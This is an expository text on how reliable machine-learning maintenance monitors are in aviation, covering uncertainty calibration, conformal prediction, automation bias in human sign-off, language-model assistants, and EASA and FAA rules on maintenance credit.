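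A drift monitor can also adapt to a fault. In a running average like the one Jensen and colleagues use, each new score moves the average by a fraction α of the gap between them. If the score rises by a steady amount r with each recording, the average follows it and the gap settles at r/α. Suppose α is 0.01, the alarm requires a gap of three standard deviations, and a growing fault raises the score by 0.02 standard deviations per recording. The gap then settles at two standard deviations, so the trend alone never triggers an alarm, even though the score rises by 20 standard deviations over 1,000 recordings. Comparing the score with a fixed baseline from when the part was known to be healthy would expose this rise.

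Input data alone can't show whether the relationship between a signal and a fault has changed. If a redesigned bearing produces the same vibration as the old one but fails at a lower vibration level, the inputs look the same as before. The operator can discover the change only by comparing the model's output with what inspections and failures show about the actual condition of parts.

Evidence that a model has started missing more faults accumulates slowly. Suppose a fleet has ten faults a year, the model normally misses 5% of them, and the operator investigates if it misses three or more in a year. If a redesign raises the miss rate to 20%, the operator has only about a one-in-three chance of noticing in the first year. This calculation assumes that somebody eventually finds every missed fault.

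## Can a model tell when its answer is unreliable?

An operator could limit the harm from distribution shift if the model gave a trustworthy measure of uncertainty with each answer. Technicians would inspect the parts with uncertain answers and rely on the model for the rest. Many models output a range or a probability, but these estimates usually come from the same training data as the answer, so conditions that make the answer wrong can make them wrong too.

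### Noise and ignorance

Suppose two engines give identical readings today, but one fails after 20 more flights and the other after 60, because their airlines fly different routes. A model that receives only the readings cannot tell them apart. Engineers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning noise in the data. With records of more engines, they could estimate the range of remaining lives more precisely, but not narrow it. That would require new information, such as readings from a better sensor or the planned routes.

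Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model trained only on engines with worn compressors has no sound basis for estimating the life of an engine with a worn fan. More data reduces this uncertainty only if it includes engines with worn fans.

A common way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The predictions are usually similar where training data are plentiful and may differ elsewhere, but they can also be similar and all wrong. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested groups of five networks on seven engineering datasets. In the hardest tests, which used conditions or faults missing from the training data, ranges meant to contain the true value 95%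 of the time did so only 60% of the time on average. The ranges tended to be wider where the errors were larger, but they were still too narrow.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a monitor gives each of 200 gearboxes a 10% probability of damage, about 20 of them should be damaged. If technicians find damage in 60, the monitor's probabilities are far too low. When a model forecasts remaining life as a 95% range, about 95% of its ranges should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage.

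A calibrated model can still be useless. In a fleet where 1% of gearboxes are damaged, a monitor that gave every gearbox a 1% probability of damage would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the damaged ones.

Wang, Vidal and Pozo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction*, show that a model's range for a bearing's remaining life can be much too narrow if it isn't calibrated. Their network made 50 predictions at each point in a bearing's life, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and the spread of the predictions gave the range. On laboratory bearings, the 95% ranges contained the true remaining life only 48% of the time. This rose to 94% after the researchers widened the ranges to match past errors on other bearings. However, they had left out four of the 15 bearings because the damage was irregular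 and followed no clear trend, and operators would most need a reliable range for bearings like these.

### A network that learns the size of its errors

Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network to output two numbers for each engine, the expected remaining life μ and a standard deviation σ. The data came from C-MAPSS, so all the engines were simulated. The network received 30 flights of data from 12 sensors, along with the flight conditions. If y is the true remaining life, the loss for one example, apart from a constant, is

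(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A larger σ shrinks the first term of the loss but increases the second. For an error of 10 flights, the loss is 3.6 if σ is 5, 2.8 if σ is 10 and 3.1 if σ is 20. Training therefore moves σ towards the typical size of the error for similar readings. Sharma also weighted examples with fewer than 30 remaining flights 2.5 times as heavily as those with 80 or more.

| Dataset | Root mean square error | Same, with 30 flights or fewer left | Average σ |
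|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 16.2 flights | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| FD002 | 19.3 flights | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| FD003 | 16.8 flights | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| FD004 | 20.0 flights | 7.2 | 10.7 |

Sharma reports that the 95% ranges covered 93.5% to 95.2% of the true lives across the four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If σ were 8.4 flights for every engine in FD001 and the errors were normally distributed, the ranges would cover only about 69%. Although σ varies between engines, well-calibrated ranges would need an average σ of roughly 15, given the errors that Sharma reports at each stage of life. The published method also caps σ at about 4.5, unless the network works on rescaled lives. The coverage figures are therefore doubtful until somebody reproduces them.

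Sharma then used the forecasts to decide which FD001 engines to send to maintenance, choosing those with a predicted life of 30 flights or fewer. Of the 100 test engines, 25 had 30 flights or fewer left. The model identified 24 of them and raised false alarms on three of the other 75. These counts depend only on the predicted life, not on σ. The small network in *Predictive Maintenance* did about as well on the same engines.

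The model overestimated the remaining life of 35 of the 100 engines, by 16 flights on average and by 50 at worst. Sharma considers this acceptable because the ranges add a safety margin. But an operator gets that margin only if the range is wide enough and they act on its low end instead of the predicted life. The learned σ also measures only noise, not uncertainty from gaps in the training data, so an engine with a fault missing from that data could receive a long predicted life and a small σ.

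### A lower bound from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range with a stated coverage rate. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, applied it to jet-engine forecasts and calculated ranges with two ends. For safety the lower end matters most, and engineers can calculate it alone:

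1. Set aside n engines that ran to failure and played no part in training.
2. For each engine, take one prediction and subtract the true remaining life. The result is the over-prediction, which is negative if the engine outlasted the forecast.
3. Sort the over-predictions from smallest to largest and take the one whose rank is (n + 1) × the desired coverage, rounded up.
4. Subtract that over-prediction from every new prediction.

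With 99 engines and 95% coverage, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Engineers therefore take the 95th smallest over-prediction, which is the fifth largest. If that over-prediction is 22 flights and the model predicts 60 flights for a new engine, the lower bound is 38 flights.

This works because, if the new engine resembles the old ones, its over-prediction is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the other 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case, the over-prediction is at most 22 flights, and the engine lasts at least as long as the bound.

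Conformal prediction needs data on more failures to reach higher coverage. It needs at least 19 engines for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9% and 9,999 for 99.99%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of engines, so the method gives no bound. Very low miss rates are hard to demonstrate because failures are scarce, and conformal prediction does not solve that problem.

### What the guarantee means

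The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 engines that engineers might have used. According to a formula in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the true coverage for a single set follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, so about one set in 20 gives a coverage below 91%. An operator has only one set and cannot tell whether it is one of these.

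The guarantee is also an average over engines. Suppose 90% of a fleet flies in mild climates, where the bound holds for 99% of engines, and 10% flies in the desert, where it holds for 59%. The bound still holds for 95% of engines overall.

In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) predicted ranges for how much repeated stress steel can withstand, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. Overall, 91.8% did, but in the quarter of samples with the highest predicted strength, only 75.8% did. Calculating a separate error margin for each quarter brought the share to between 91.7% and 93.9% in all four, and made the ranges 12% wider on average. An operator could do the same for each climate or engine type, but would need data from engines that had run to failure in every group.

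The engines set aside to calculate conformal ranges must not be ones used to train the model. When Lawal and colleagues set aside whole simulated jet engines, the ranges contained the true value for new engines 96% of the time. When they set aside random flights by engines also used for training, this coverage fell to 90%. In the worst group of engines, sorted by remaining life, it fell from 90% to 78%. The model made smaller errors on engines it had trained on, so ranges based on those errors were too narrow for new engines.

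### Tests under distribution shift

Conformal prediction assumes that new engines resemble the old ones (exchangeability). Lawal and colleagues tested four conformal methods on data that met this assumption and data that did not. On data like the training data, every method had at least 94.6% coverage, the share of predictions that contain the true value, on every dataset. In the hardest tests, the three methods that always give an answer averaged between 48% and 75% coverage.

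Coverage depended heavily on how the test data differed from the training data. An ordinary conformal method trained on jet engines with compressor wear still had 94% coverage on a set that also included fan wear. Its wide ranges probably helped, since they spanned roughly 80 flights on a scale that stopped at 125. Results were much worse when the inputs went beyond the training range. Another conformal method, trained on a ship's gas turbine at up to 21 knots, had 54% coverage at 24 to 27 knots. One method without conformal calibration covered every case in that test, but its ranges were twice as wide as the whole span of possible values.

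*Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (2026) reports tests in which simulated engines moved between one flight condition (FD001) and six (FD002). The target was 80%.

| Training data | Test data | Coverage before conformal correction | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | FD001 | 59.0% | 80.0% |
| FD002 | FD002 | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| FD001 | FD002 | 69.6% | 80.6% |
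| FD002 | FD001 | 59.3% | 80.3% |

The original ranges were about as poor without a shift as with one, so the shift was not the main problem. For the two transfers, the researchers also retrained the model on a small set of labelled engines from the new conditions. An airline could do that only after some of its own engines had worn out.

Results on real aircraft parts are encouraging but few. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between aircraft and positions on three cabin-air compressors, and the true value fell within the 95% range for 93% to 97% of predictions, depending on the compressor. Each percentage comes from many predictions for one compressor, so the evidence covers only three parts. The researchers do not report this percentage for their test of all 18 compressors, in which several forecasts were poor.

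Zhang and colleagues propose a warning based on the weak early trend behind three of those poor forecasts. An operator could measure the trend after the first fifth of the data and, if it was weak, widen the forecast range or keep watching. They found this sign after seeing which forecasts had failed, so it needs testing on other compressors.

### Repairs for conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to past engines that resemble the new one. Suppose the new engine flies in the desert, as only ten of the 99 past engines did. If those ten and the new engine each have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the new engine accounts for 1/11, or about 9%, of the total weight. The past errors cover only the other 91%, which is too little for a 95% bound, so the method gives no answer, which researchers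 call abstaining.

In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, this method kept its coverage near 95% under mild shifts. In the hardest tests, it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 37% for the jet engines with the unfamiliar fault. The answers it still gave were not always reliable. On a dataset about concrete strength, it answered only 3% of cases, and its ranges contained the true value in 67% of those.

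Weighting corrects for new operating conditions but not for a change in how the readings relate to a part's remaining life. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proposes a version of conformal prediction for gradual drift that can give recent errors more weight. An operator could also adjust the bound whenever a part's true life becomes known. Both methods need a steady supply of data from recent failures, which are scarce when maintenance is good.

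### Detecting unfamiliar data

Drift monitoring mostly follows a fleet over time. A detector of unfamiliar data instead checks the readings behind each prediction and measures how far they are from the training data. Suppose fuel flow and exhaust temperature normally rise together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If x and y are the two readings, in standard deviations from their averages, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

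distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If fuel flow and temperature are both two standard deviations high, the distance is 2.1, which is not unusual. If fuel flow is two standard deviations high and temperature is two low, the distance is 8.9, although each reading alone is no more extreme than before. The system can abstain from answering when the distance is above a chosen limit.

Like drift monitors, such detectors miss changes that leave the readings looking normal. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from before December to estimate carbon monoxide levels from cheap air-quality sensors, then tested them over the winter. Each input stayed within its training range for at least 98.4% of hours. Yet from December to March, one model's 95% ranges contained the actual level only 69% to 74% of the time each month, because cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensors responded.

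A detector can flag unfamiliar readings, but it can't identify whether a new route, a broken sensor or a new kind of damage caused them. If engineers dismiss its alerts as data problems, they may discard the only sign of a fault that the main model never learned.

### Checks against physics and a second monitor

Physical knowledge provides a way to check a model's forecast without relying on its training data. A damaged bearing does not heal, so its remaining life cannot rise from 40 flights to 70 without a repair or a change in use. If the forecast rises this way, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and a technician should inspect the bearing. Vibration can fall as the edges of a pit in the bearing wear smooth, and this check could catch a model that is misled by the fall.

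Wang, Vidal and Pozo applied the same principle during training, by penalizing forecasts that rise. This made the forecasts more plausible, but it also weakens the check, because a network trained to produce steadily falling forecasts may keep producing them when its estimate is wrong.

For diagnosis, software can check a learned model's output against the vibration spectrum at the bearing's calculated fault frequency. If the model reports a healthy bearing but the envelope spectrum has a clear peak at that frequency, 108 Hz, the disagreement is a reason to inspect the bearing. A physical model can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple one that assumed compressors wear at a constant average rate, and its average errors of about 1,500 to 2,700 hours were the largest in each of the three transfer tests.

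A second monitor helps most if it uses a different signal from the first, such as metal in the oil rather than vibration. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy parts. If their errors are independent and technicians inspect whenever either raises an alert, the pair misses 1% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The pair misses more faults if both monitors tend to miss the same ones. Inspecting only when both raise an alert would be far less safe, because the pair would miss 19% of faults if their errors were independent.

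### Inspecting when the model abstains

The safest response to an uncertain answer is to carry out the scheduled inspection. The operator should do the same when data are missing or the checks disagree. The part then gets the protection it had before the monitor existed, if the operator has kept the staff, tools and time for the inspection. This works for a gearbox that wears slowly, but not for a rocket engine in flight, which nobody can inspect.

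A model provides much less benefit if it often declines to answer. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 inspections due each year at $2,000 each, and the monitor costs $400,000 a year to run. When the model answers, it clears 98% of the parts and sends the other 2% for inspection.

| Share of cases in which the model abstains | Inspections avoided | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 980 | $1,560,000 |
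| 10% | 882 | $1,364,000 |
| 37% | 617 | $834,000 |
| 85% | 147 | −$106,000 |

The monitor loses money once it abstains in more than about 80% of cases. That threshold would be lower if short-notice inspections cost more than planned ones.

The rule for abstaining also determines where the model's benefit is lost. Sharma suggests an extra inspection whenever σ is more than 15% of the predicted life. If σ were 8.4 flights, its average on FD001, that rule would require an extra inspection for every engine with a predicted life below 56 flights, so the model's prediction would seldom be enough on its own near the end of an engine's life.

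Abstaining improves safety only to the extent that the model abstains on faults it would otherwise miss. Suppose a model that always answers misses 10 of 100 faults. If it instead abstains on a random 37% of cases, and inspections find every fault in those cases, it still misses about six. If the 37% includes nine of the ten faults it would have missed, it misses one. Both versions avoid about the same number of inspections, so an operator can tell them apart only by counting the missed faults among the parts that the model cleared.

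## Does a human sign-off catch the model's errors?

Companies that sell health monitoring often stress that a person makes the decision, using the model's output only as advice. In aviation that person is usually a licensed engineer, who signs for the work and so takes responsibility for it. But the signature makes a missed fault less likely only if the engineer has a way to notice the model's error, and enough time and doubt to check.

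EASA's guidance on machine learning gives two maintenance examples that show how much a person's ability to catch the model's errors can vary. In one, a planner decides when to inspect an aircraft for corrosion. In the other, an inspector looks for damage in thermal images.

### A planner who never sees the metal

Airlines currently inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust based on how much corrosion earlier inspections found across the fleet. In EASA's example, a model would instead estimate the corrosion risk in each area of each aircraft. Its inputs would include where the aircraft had been, the temperature and rainfall there, its exposure to de-icing agents and pollutants, and whether it had carried seafood. The model would also learn from corrosion found on other aircraft. The planner would receive either a regular report, perhaps weekly, or a warning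 when an area's risk crossed an alert threshold.

EASA classifies this system as Level 1A, its lowest level of AI, because it gives the planner information without suggesting an action. EASA also discusses Level 1B, for software that supports the decision itself. At both levels, the planner has to weigh the predicted risk against practical matters such as hangar space, access to the area and other work due at the same time. The planner can order an inspection that the software's output did not call for, or reject one that it did.

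A planner who signs off on a model's corrosion predictions has full authority over when to inspect but almost no evidence for judging the predictions. If the model predicts heavy corrosion, a mechanic opens up the area and finds out whether the prediction was right. If it predicts very little and the planner postpones the inspection, nobody looks at the metal until the later date. A planner who wanted to check the low estimate would have only the aircraft's history, which the model has already used.

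EASA expects benefits from both kinds of prediction. Earlier inspections would limit the damage on heavily exposed aircraft, while later ones would save money and avoid the harm mechanics can do when they open up a structure. The human check is much weaker for the later inspections, although the system has the same level in both cases. The level describes how the software and the planner share the task. A planner can make the final decision and still depend on the model for nearly all the relevant information.

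### An inspector who has the image

The second example is the inspection of composite structures, such as honeycomb-core panels. An inspector warms the part and photographs it with an infrared camera in a cooler room. Damage or trapped water changes how the material stores and conducts heat, so it appears as a warmer or cooler patch. A model in the portable test equipment would highlight suspicious areas and classify the damage by type and severity. It could also look up earlier repairs and the largest damage allowed at that location, which inspectors now have to find in handbooks.

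EASA puts this system at Level 1B. The inspector still signs off the inspection and decides whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a closer inspection or repair before the aircraft flies again. Unlike the corrosion planner, the inspector can look at the image the model used and disagree with the model's result.

EASA hopes the model will make inspections more consistent, because much maintenance happens at night and people's attention varies over a shift. But it warns of "complacency and over-reliance", because a confident inspector may check a detail less thoroughly than today if the model marks it as harmless. Many of these inspections exist to find damage before it grows to a critical size, so a miss can affect safety. EASA adds that safety management systems already deal with such human factors when a person makes the final decision. This is only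 partly reassuring, because those systems are improved largely by studying errors that somebody notices.

EASA's proposed acceptance check would not show whether inspectors catch the model's errors either. Manufacturers already supply test pieces with artificial defects for adjusting inspection equipment. EASA would extend this practice to machine learning by having the user train the model on a data set defined by the aircraft manufacturer, then show that it classifies every standard sample correctly. If the standard samples included ten defects, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than 26% of such defects. The check would not test how an inspector behaves after months of using the model.

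### When staff stop checking

Experiments in other fields support EASA's warning. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended responses. When the computer failed to mention an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it facing the same events. The instruments showed the correct information to both groups.

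People may miss more of an automated aid's errors when its reliability is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored simulated engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed the same, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better, which suggests that the other tasks drew attention away from the gauges because the system seemed to be handling them.

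Professional training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays, a task that resembles reading thermal images. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each X-ray, supposedly from an AI system. In the main set of 40 cases, the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

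| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | about 45% |

None of these people were aircraft inspectors, so the percentages do not apply directly to them. An inspector can take a second image or examine the part by another method, which the radiologists could not do. But an inspector with several aircraft to finish by morning resembles the people doing three tasks at once more than those who only watched the gauges.

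An invented example shows when an aid makes an inspection worse. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 5% of damage and a model misses 10%. The inspector confirms everything that the model highlights, but accepts some of the images it clears without a proper look. When the inspector does look, the chance of missing the damage is still 5%. If a is the share of cleared images that the inspector accepts unchecked, then

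damage missed = 10% × (a + (1 − a) × 5%)

| Cleared images accepted unchecked | Damage missed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.1% |
| All | 10% |

An inspector who checks every image misses a tenth as much damage with the model as without it. But if the inspector skips more than about 47% of the images the model cleared, the inspection is worse than it was without the model. The airline's records would not show this, because every image would still be signed.

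### When staff stop believing the alerts

False alarms cause the opposite problem. When most alerts lead staff to remove a part that has no fault, they learn to delay acting on the next alert. Aviation Week reported in October 2026 that false alerts were testing trust in predictive maintenance systems.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave alarms to people who were busy with another task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be real.

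That habit would undo much of a monitor's benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 gearboxes, the monitor detected eight of the ten damaged ones, and 40% of its alerts were real. If maintenance staff acted on 40% of the alerts and could not tell which were real, they would catch on average 3.2 of the ten damaged gearboxes, so recall would fall from 80% for the monitor alone to 32% for the monitor and staff together. Experienced staff can probably choose better than at random, but they would be using their own judgement to dismiss alerts, and the faults that the monitor was bought to find are often ones that look harmless to people.

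Ignoring some alerts can be reasonable when false alarms are frequent. A team with time for five inspections a night cannot follow up 20 alerts. But even an alert that is usually wrong can be worth acting on when a missed fault could destroy an aircraft, and people judge which alerts are worth following up mostly from recent experience. An airline can counter this reliance on recent experience by telling staff what the workshop found after each alert, including when an unconvincing alert turned out to indicate a real fault.

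Making the monitor less sensitive reduces alarm fatigue, but the monitor then misses more faults. Its remaining alerts are also more often right, which gives the airline's staff more reason to trust it when it reports nothing. They may therefore check less carefully when there are more missed faults to catch.

### What makes a check independent

EASA's glossary defines "independence" in system assurance as separating responsibilities so that developers do not evaluate their own work alone. In a safety assessment, it defines the term as making it unlikely that a single cause defeats two protections at once. An engineer's sign-off separates responsibilities because the engineer did not build the model, but it protects much less against a single cause of failure if the engineer's only evidence is the model's output.

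Suppose a maintenance controller signs off a gearbox because the model shows a green symbol beside it. If the vibration sensor has come loose, or the software has filtered out a brief spike, the model and the controller are both wrong for the same reason. A second controller looking at the same symbol would not catch the error. An explanation written by the model would not reveal it either, because it describes only the data the model received.

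Showing the engineer the raw data helps with errors in the analysis, but not with a faulty sensor. The engineer can also still miss problems in the data. The engineer who downloaded the helicopter G-WNSR's vibration data had the exceedances available but did not identify them. Some damage is hard for both people and models to detect. If the inspector in the invented example missed half of the damage that the model misses, instead of 5%, checking every image would still leave 5% of all damage undetected, the same as with no model.

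The strongest check uses evidence that the model did not, such as an ultrasonic scan of a panel that the model assessed from a thermal image, or a direct look at metal that a corrosion model has cleared. If the inspector has to use the same evidence as the model, they can record a judgement before seeing the model's answer, so that the answer cannot influence the judgement. Any disagreement is then a reason to look more closely. Working this way takes up most of the time that the model was supposed to save, so an airline might do it only for the most critical structures and a random sample of the rest.

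Rechecking a random sample of the images a model has cleared is a slow way to measure missed damage. If the model clears 10,000 images a year and ten of them contain damage, a random 5% will include one of the ten about every two years. Airlines can learn faster by testing the inspectors. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A maintenance organisation could similarly insert images of known damage, marked as cleared by the model, and count how many the inspectors catch. If they missed six of 60, the 95% interval for their miss rate would run from about 4% to 21%. Even an estimate this imprecise is far better than assuming that inspectors looked at every image they signed off.

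### Language-model assistants

A language model can turn an alert into a suggested cause and repair, or answer a mechanic's question about the manual. AVM Magazine's *Veryon AIRE Redefines Aviation Maintenance with AI-Powered Intelligence Across the Entire Fleet* describes one such commercial assistant. Mechanics can ask it about a job's work instructions and have it identify the exact parts they need.

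Large manufacturers are also connecting their alerts and manuals. Boeing (2026) calls Dataliner an "AI-powered data intelligence platform". It combines technical and operational data from an airline's whole fleet to help plan maintenance and identify emerging risks, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner* (2026). The airline keeps its own data, according to *Boeing stellt KI-Datenplattform Dataliner für Airlines vor* (airliners.de, 2026). Dataliner will be the common base for several of Boeing's existing services and for new AI tools, though these descriptions do not present it as a chatbot.

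Two Boeing services already cover much of a mechanic's job. Airplane Health Management sends faults and predictive alerts to maintenance staff before the aircraft lands, along with recommended corrective actions. Toolbox holds the maintenance, fault-isolation and structural repair manuals, and Boeing says it connects with Airplane Health Management. This can save a mechanic a long search, but the alert, the proposed repair and the instructions may then all come through Boeing's software. If they agree, that may be only because they start from the same diagnosis. If that diagnosis is wrong, the mechanic can follow the instructions correctly and still make the wrong repair.

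Some of an assistant's errors are easier for a mechanic to catch than others. An invented part number will probably be discovered when somebody tries to order the part. Errors that look plausible are harder to spot, such as a tightening torque that is 20% too low, an instruction that is correct for a different version of the aircraft, or a procedure with one warning left out. A mechanic who knows the job well may notice these errors, but is also the least likely to need the assistant's help.

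Looking up documents before answering does not prevent such errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial assistants for lawyers that search a legal database and cite what they find. The main products gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, and aircraft manuals are more orderly than case law, so these rates are a poor guide to how a maintenance assistant would perform in late 2026. It is still useful to count unsupported citations as errors, as the study did, because a busy reader is most likely to accept an error of this kind when the cited source is real.

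Even a low error rate matters at an airline's scale. Suppose mechanics ask an assistant 200 questions a night and 1% of the answers contain a wrong instruction. If they check nine in ten answers against the approved manual, they will still act on about 73 wrong instructions a year. Many would be harmless or show up in a later test, but the airline could not control which ones. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.2% but mechanics began checking only half of its answers, they would still act on about 73 a year.

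Unlike a corrosion planner, a mechanic has an approved manual that exists separately from the model. An assistant that opens the relevant page, with the aircraft's serial number and the revision date visible, lets the mechanic read the instruction directly. If the assistant summarises the page instead, the mechanic reads the model's output rather than the only independent evidence for checking it.

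## When may monitoring replace an inspection?

An inspection catches faults that a monitor misses only while someone still carries it out. Maintenance credit is a regulator's approval to replace or drop a required inspection, or to extend the interval between inspections, because a monitor covers the same fault.

The rules for credit cover monitors with or without machine learning. Helicopter makers and airlines follow different routes.

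### The helicopter route

The FAA published its helicopter guidance in 2003 as MG 15, a part of Advisory Circular 29-2C. The FAA defines credit to cover any monitor that "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance practices or flight operations (quoted in *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, Walz, 2012). A manufacturer using MG 15 describes the credit it wants and rates how severe a wrong result would be. It then gets the airborne and ground equipment approved, explains the physics of the fault, validates the monitor and introduces it to service under controlled conditions (*Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies*, Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020).

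In *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), the European regulator EASA stopped recognizing MG 15 for vibration monitoring and replaced it with guidance that sets out similar steps in much more detail.

This invented example applies the steps to a single part. Technicians check a magnetic plug in a helicopter's gearbox for metal every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer wants to extend the interval to 500 hours because vibration monitoring covers one of the gearbox's bearings. If that bearing broke up, the helicopter would crash.

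The manufacturer first names the part, the damage the monitor should detect, and the change it wants. Here the damage is flaking of the bearing's outer ring. But the plug collects metal from other bearings and gears, so the old inspection also protects parts that the vibration monitor may not cover. The manufacturer would have to show that something else protects those parts, or leave the inspection as it is.

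Next, the manufacturer rates what would happen if the monitor failed and the damage went unnoticed. EASA limits how often the monitoring system may fail, and relaxes the limit if another inspection would catch the damage in time. It also sets a software assurance level, of which A is the strictest. These are some of the combinations:

| Result of undetected damage | Other inspections that would catch it in time | Limit on monitor failures, per flight hour | Software level |
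|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | None | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Catastrophic | One | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Hazardous | One | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Two or more | 10⁻⁴ | C |

Suppose tests show that a damaged bearing sheds enough metal for technicians to notice it on the plug at least 300 hours before the bearing fails. If they checked the plug every 500 hours, those 300 hours could pass between checks, so the check would not count as a backup and the monitor would have to meet the strictest limit. If they checked every 250 hours, at least one check would always fall within the 300 hours, so the manufacturer asks for 250 hours and the limit becomes 10⁻⁷.

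These limits cover only breakdowns of the monitoring system, such as lost or corrupted data that nobody notices. The manufacturer needs separate evidence that a working monitor can recognize damage.

The sensors and computers on the helicopter go through the same approval as other airborne equipment. The ground part is harder to approve because it often runs on ordinary office computers. At levels A and B, EASA does not accept such a computer as the only means of processing the data unless something independent checks the results. In *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, Rajamani writes that MG 15 suggests dissimilar hardware, parallel data paths or independently developed software for this check. An independent check might have revealed the alerts that the ground computer left out of its summary screens before the G-REDL accident.

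### Evidence that the monitor works

EASA expects direct evidence from damaged parts before it gives credit for monitoring. Engineers can run a deliberately damaged bearing on a test rig. They can also use a bearing damaged in service on a helicopter, if the records show how bad the damage was and how the vibration changed. They need to establish how fast the damage grows and how clearly the monitor detects it.

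The shortest warning interval must be at least three times the longest permitted gap between reviews of the data. EASA describes a review at least every 15 flight hours as industry best practice, which would require 45 hours of warning. The bearing in the example passes if its shortest interval is 60 hours. The tail rotor bearing on the S-92 helicopter G-WNSR would probably have failed. Its operator downloaded data every five flight hours, so the rule would have required 15 hours of warning, but the crew lost control after only a few.

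When a failure would be catastrophic, EASA suggests seven tests of how the damage grows and seven of how well the monitor detects it. It suggests four of each for a simple application that exceeds the minimum performance. In the example, monitoring gearbox vibration is complex, but the 250-hour check could catch the damage on its own, so the starting point would be five tests of each kind.

If the monitor detected the damage in all five tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 45%. With seven tests it would be 35%. EASA also requires engineers to measure the strength of the damage signal and show that it would stay clearly above the alert threshold in the worst combination of helicopter, assembly and flying conditions. This is a reasonable argument when engineers understand the bearing's vibration well, but EASA calls the result a "qualitative evaluation". The evaluation does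 not provide a miss rate for calculating the risk of an accident.

After approval, the manufacturer monitors a controlled introduction to service. EASA recommends at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. If damage to the bearing begins once in 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing even one case in 5,000 hours is only about 5%. The trial can show whether downloads work and how often the monitor raises false alarms, but it provides very little evidence of how often the monitor misses faults.

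EASA normally lets the credit take effect before this trial ends. If the manufacturer needs data from the trial to complete its case, EASA grants only partial credit, or none, until it has reviewed those data, so the old inspection continues at least in part. Keeping the 100-hour check throughout every trial would be safer, because technicians could compare the monitor's output with what they find on the plug.

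With the credit in the example, technicians check the plug four times in 1,000 hours instead of ten. If the monitor breaks down, the operator has to repair it within a set time or return to the old schedule.

EASA requires the same evidence for alerts from a learned model as for alerts from a fixed limit. Without that evidence, staff may not use the model's output for credit, even to help decide whether another alert is genuine. The suggested number of tests is for processing techniques that engineers have experience with, so a new kind of model may need more.

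### The airline route

Most airliner maintenance schedules begin with MSG-3, a method published by the trade association Airlines for America. Manufacturers, suppliers and regulators use it to choose the maintenance tasks for each new type of aircraft. According to Rajamani, they first rate the severity of each way a system can fail, then choose a task for each cause. The task may be lubrication, a check, an inspection, a restoration or a replacement. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, they recommend a redesign. The chosen tasks go into a report, which the manufacturer and then each airline use to write their own maintenance documents.

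Issue Paper 180, dated April 2018, added a third level of analysis, in which monitoring can replace a task chosen earlier. An international board of aviation regulators approved the paper, with amendments dated 2021 and 2023. The manufacturer can propose a full alternative to the task or a hybrid that keeps part of it.

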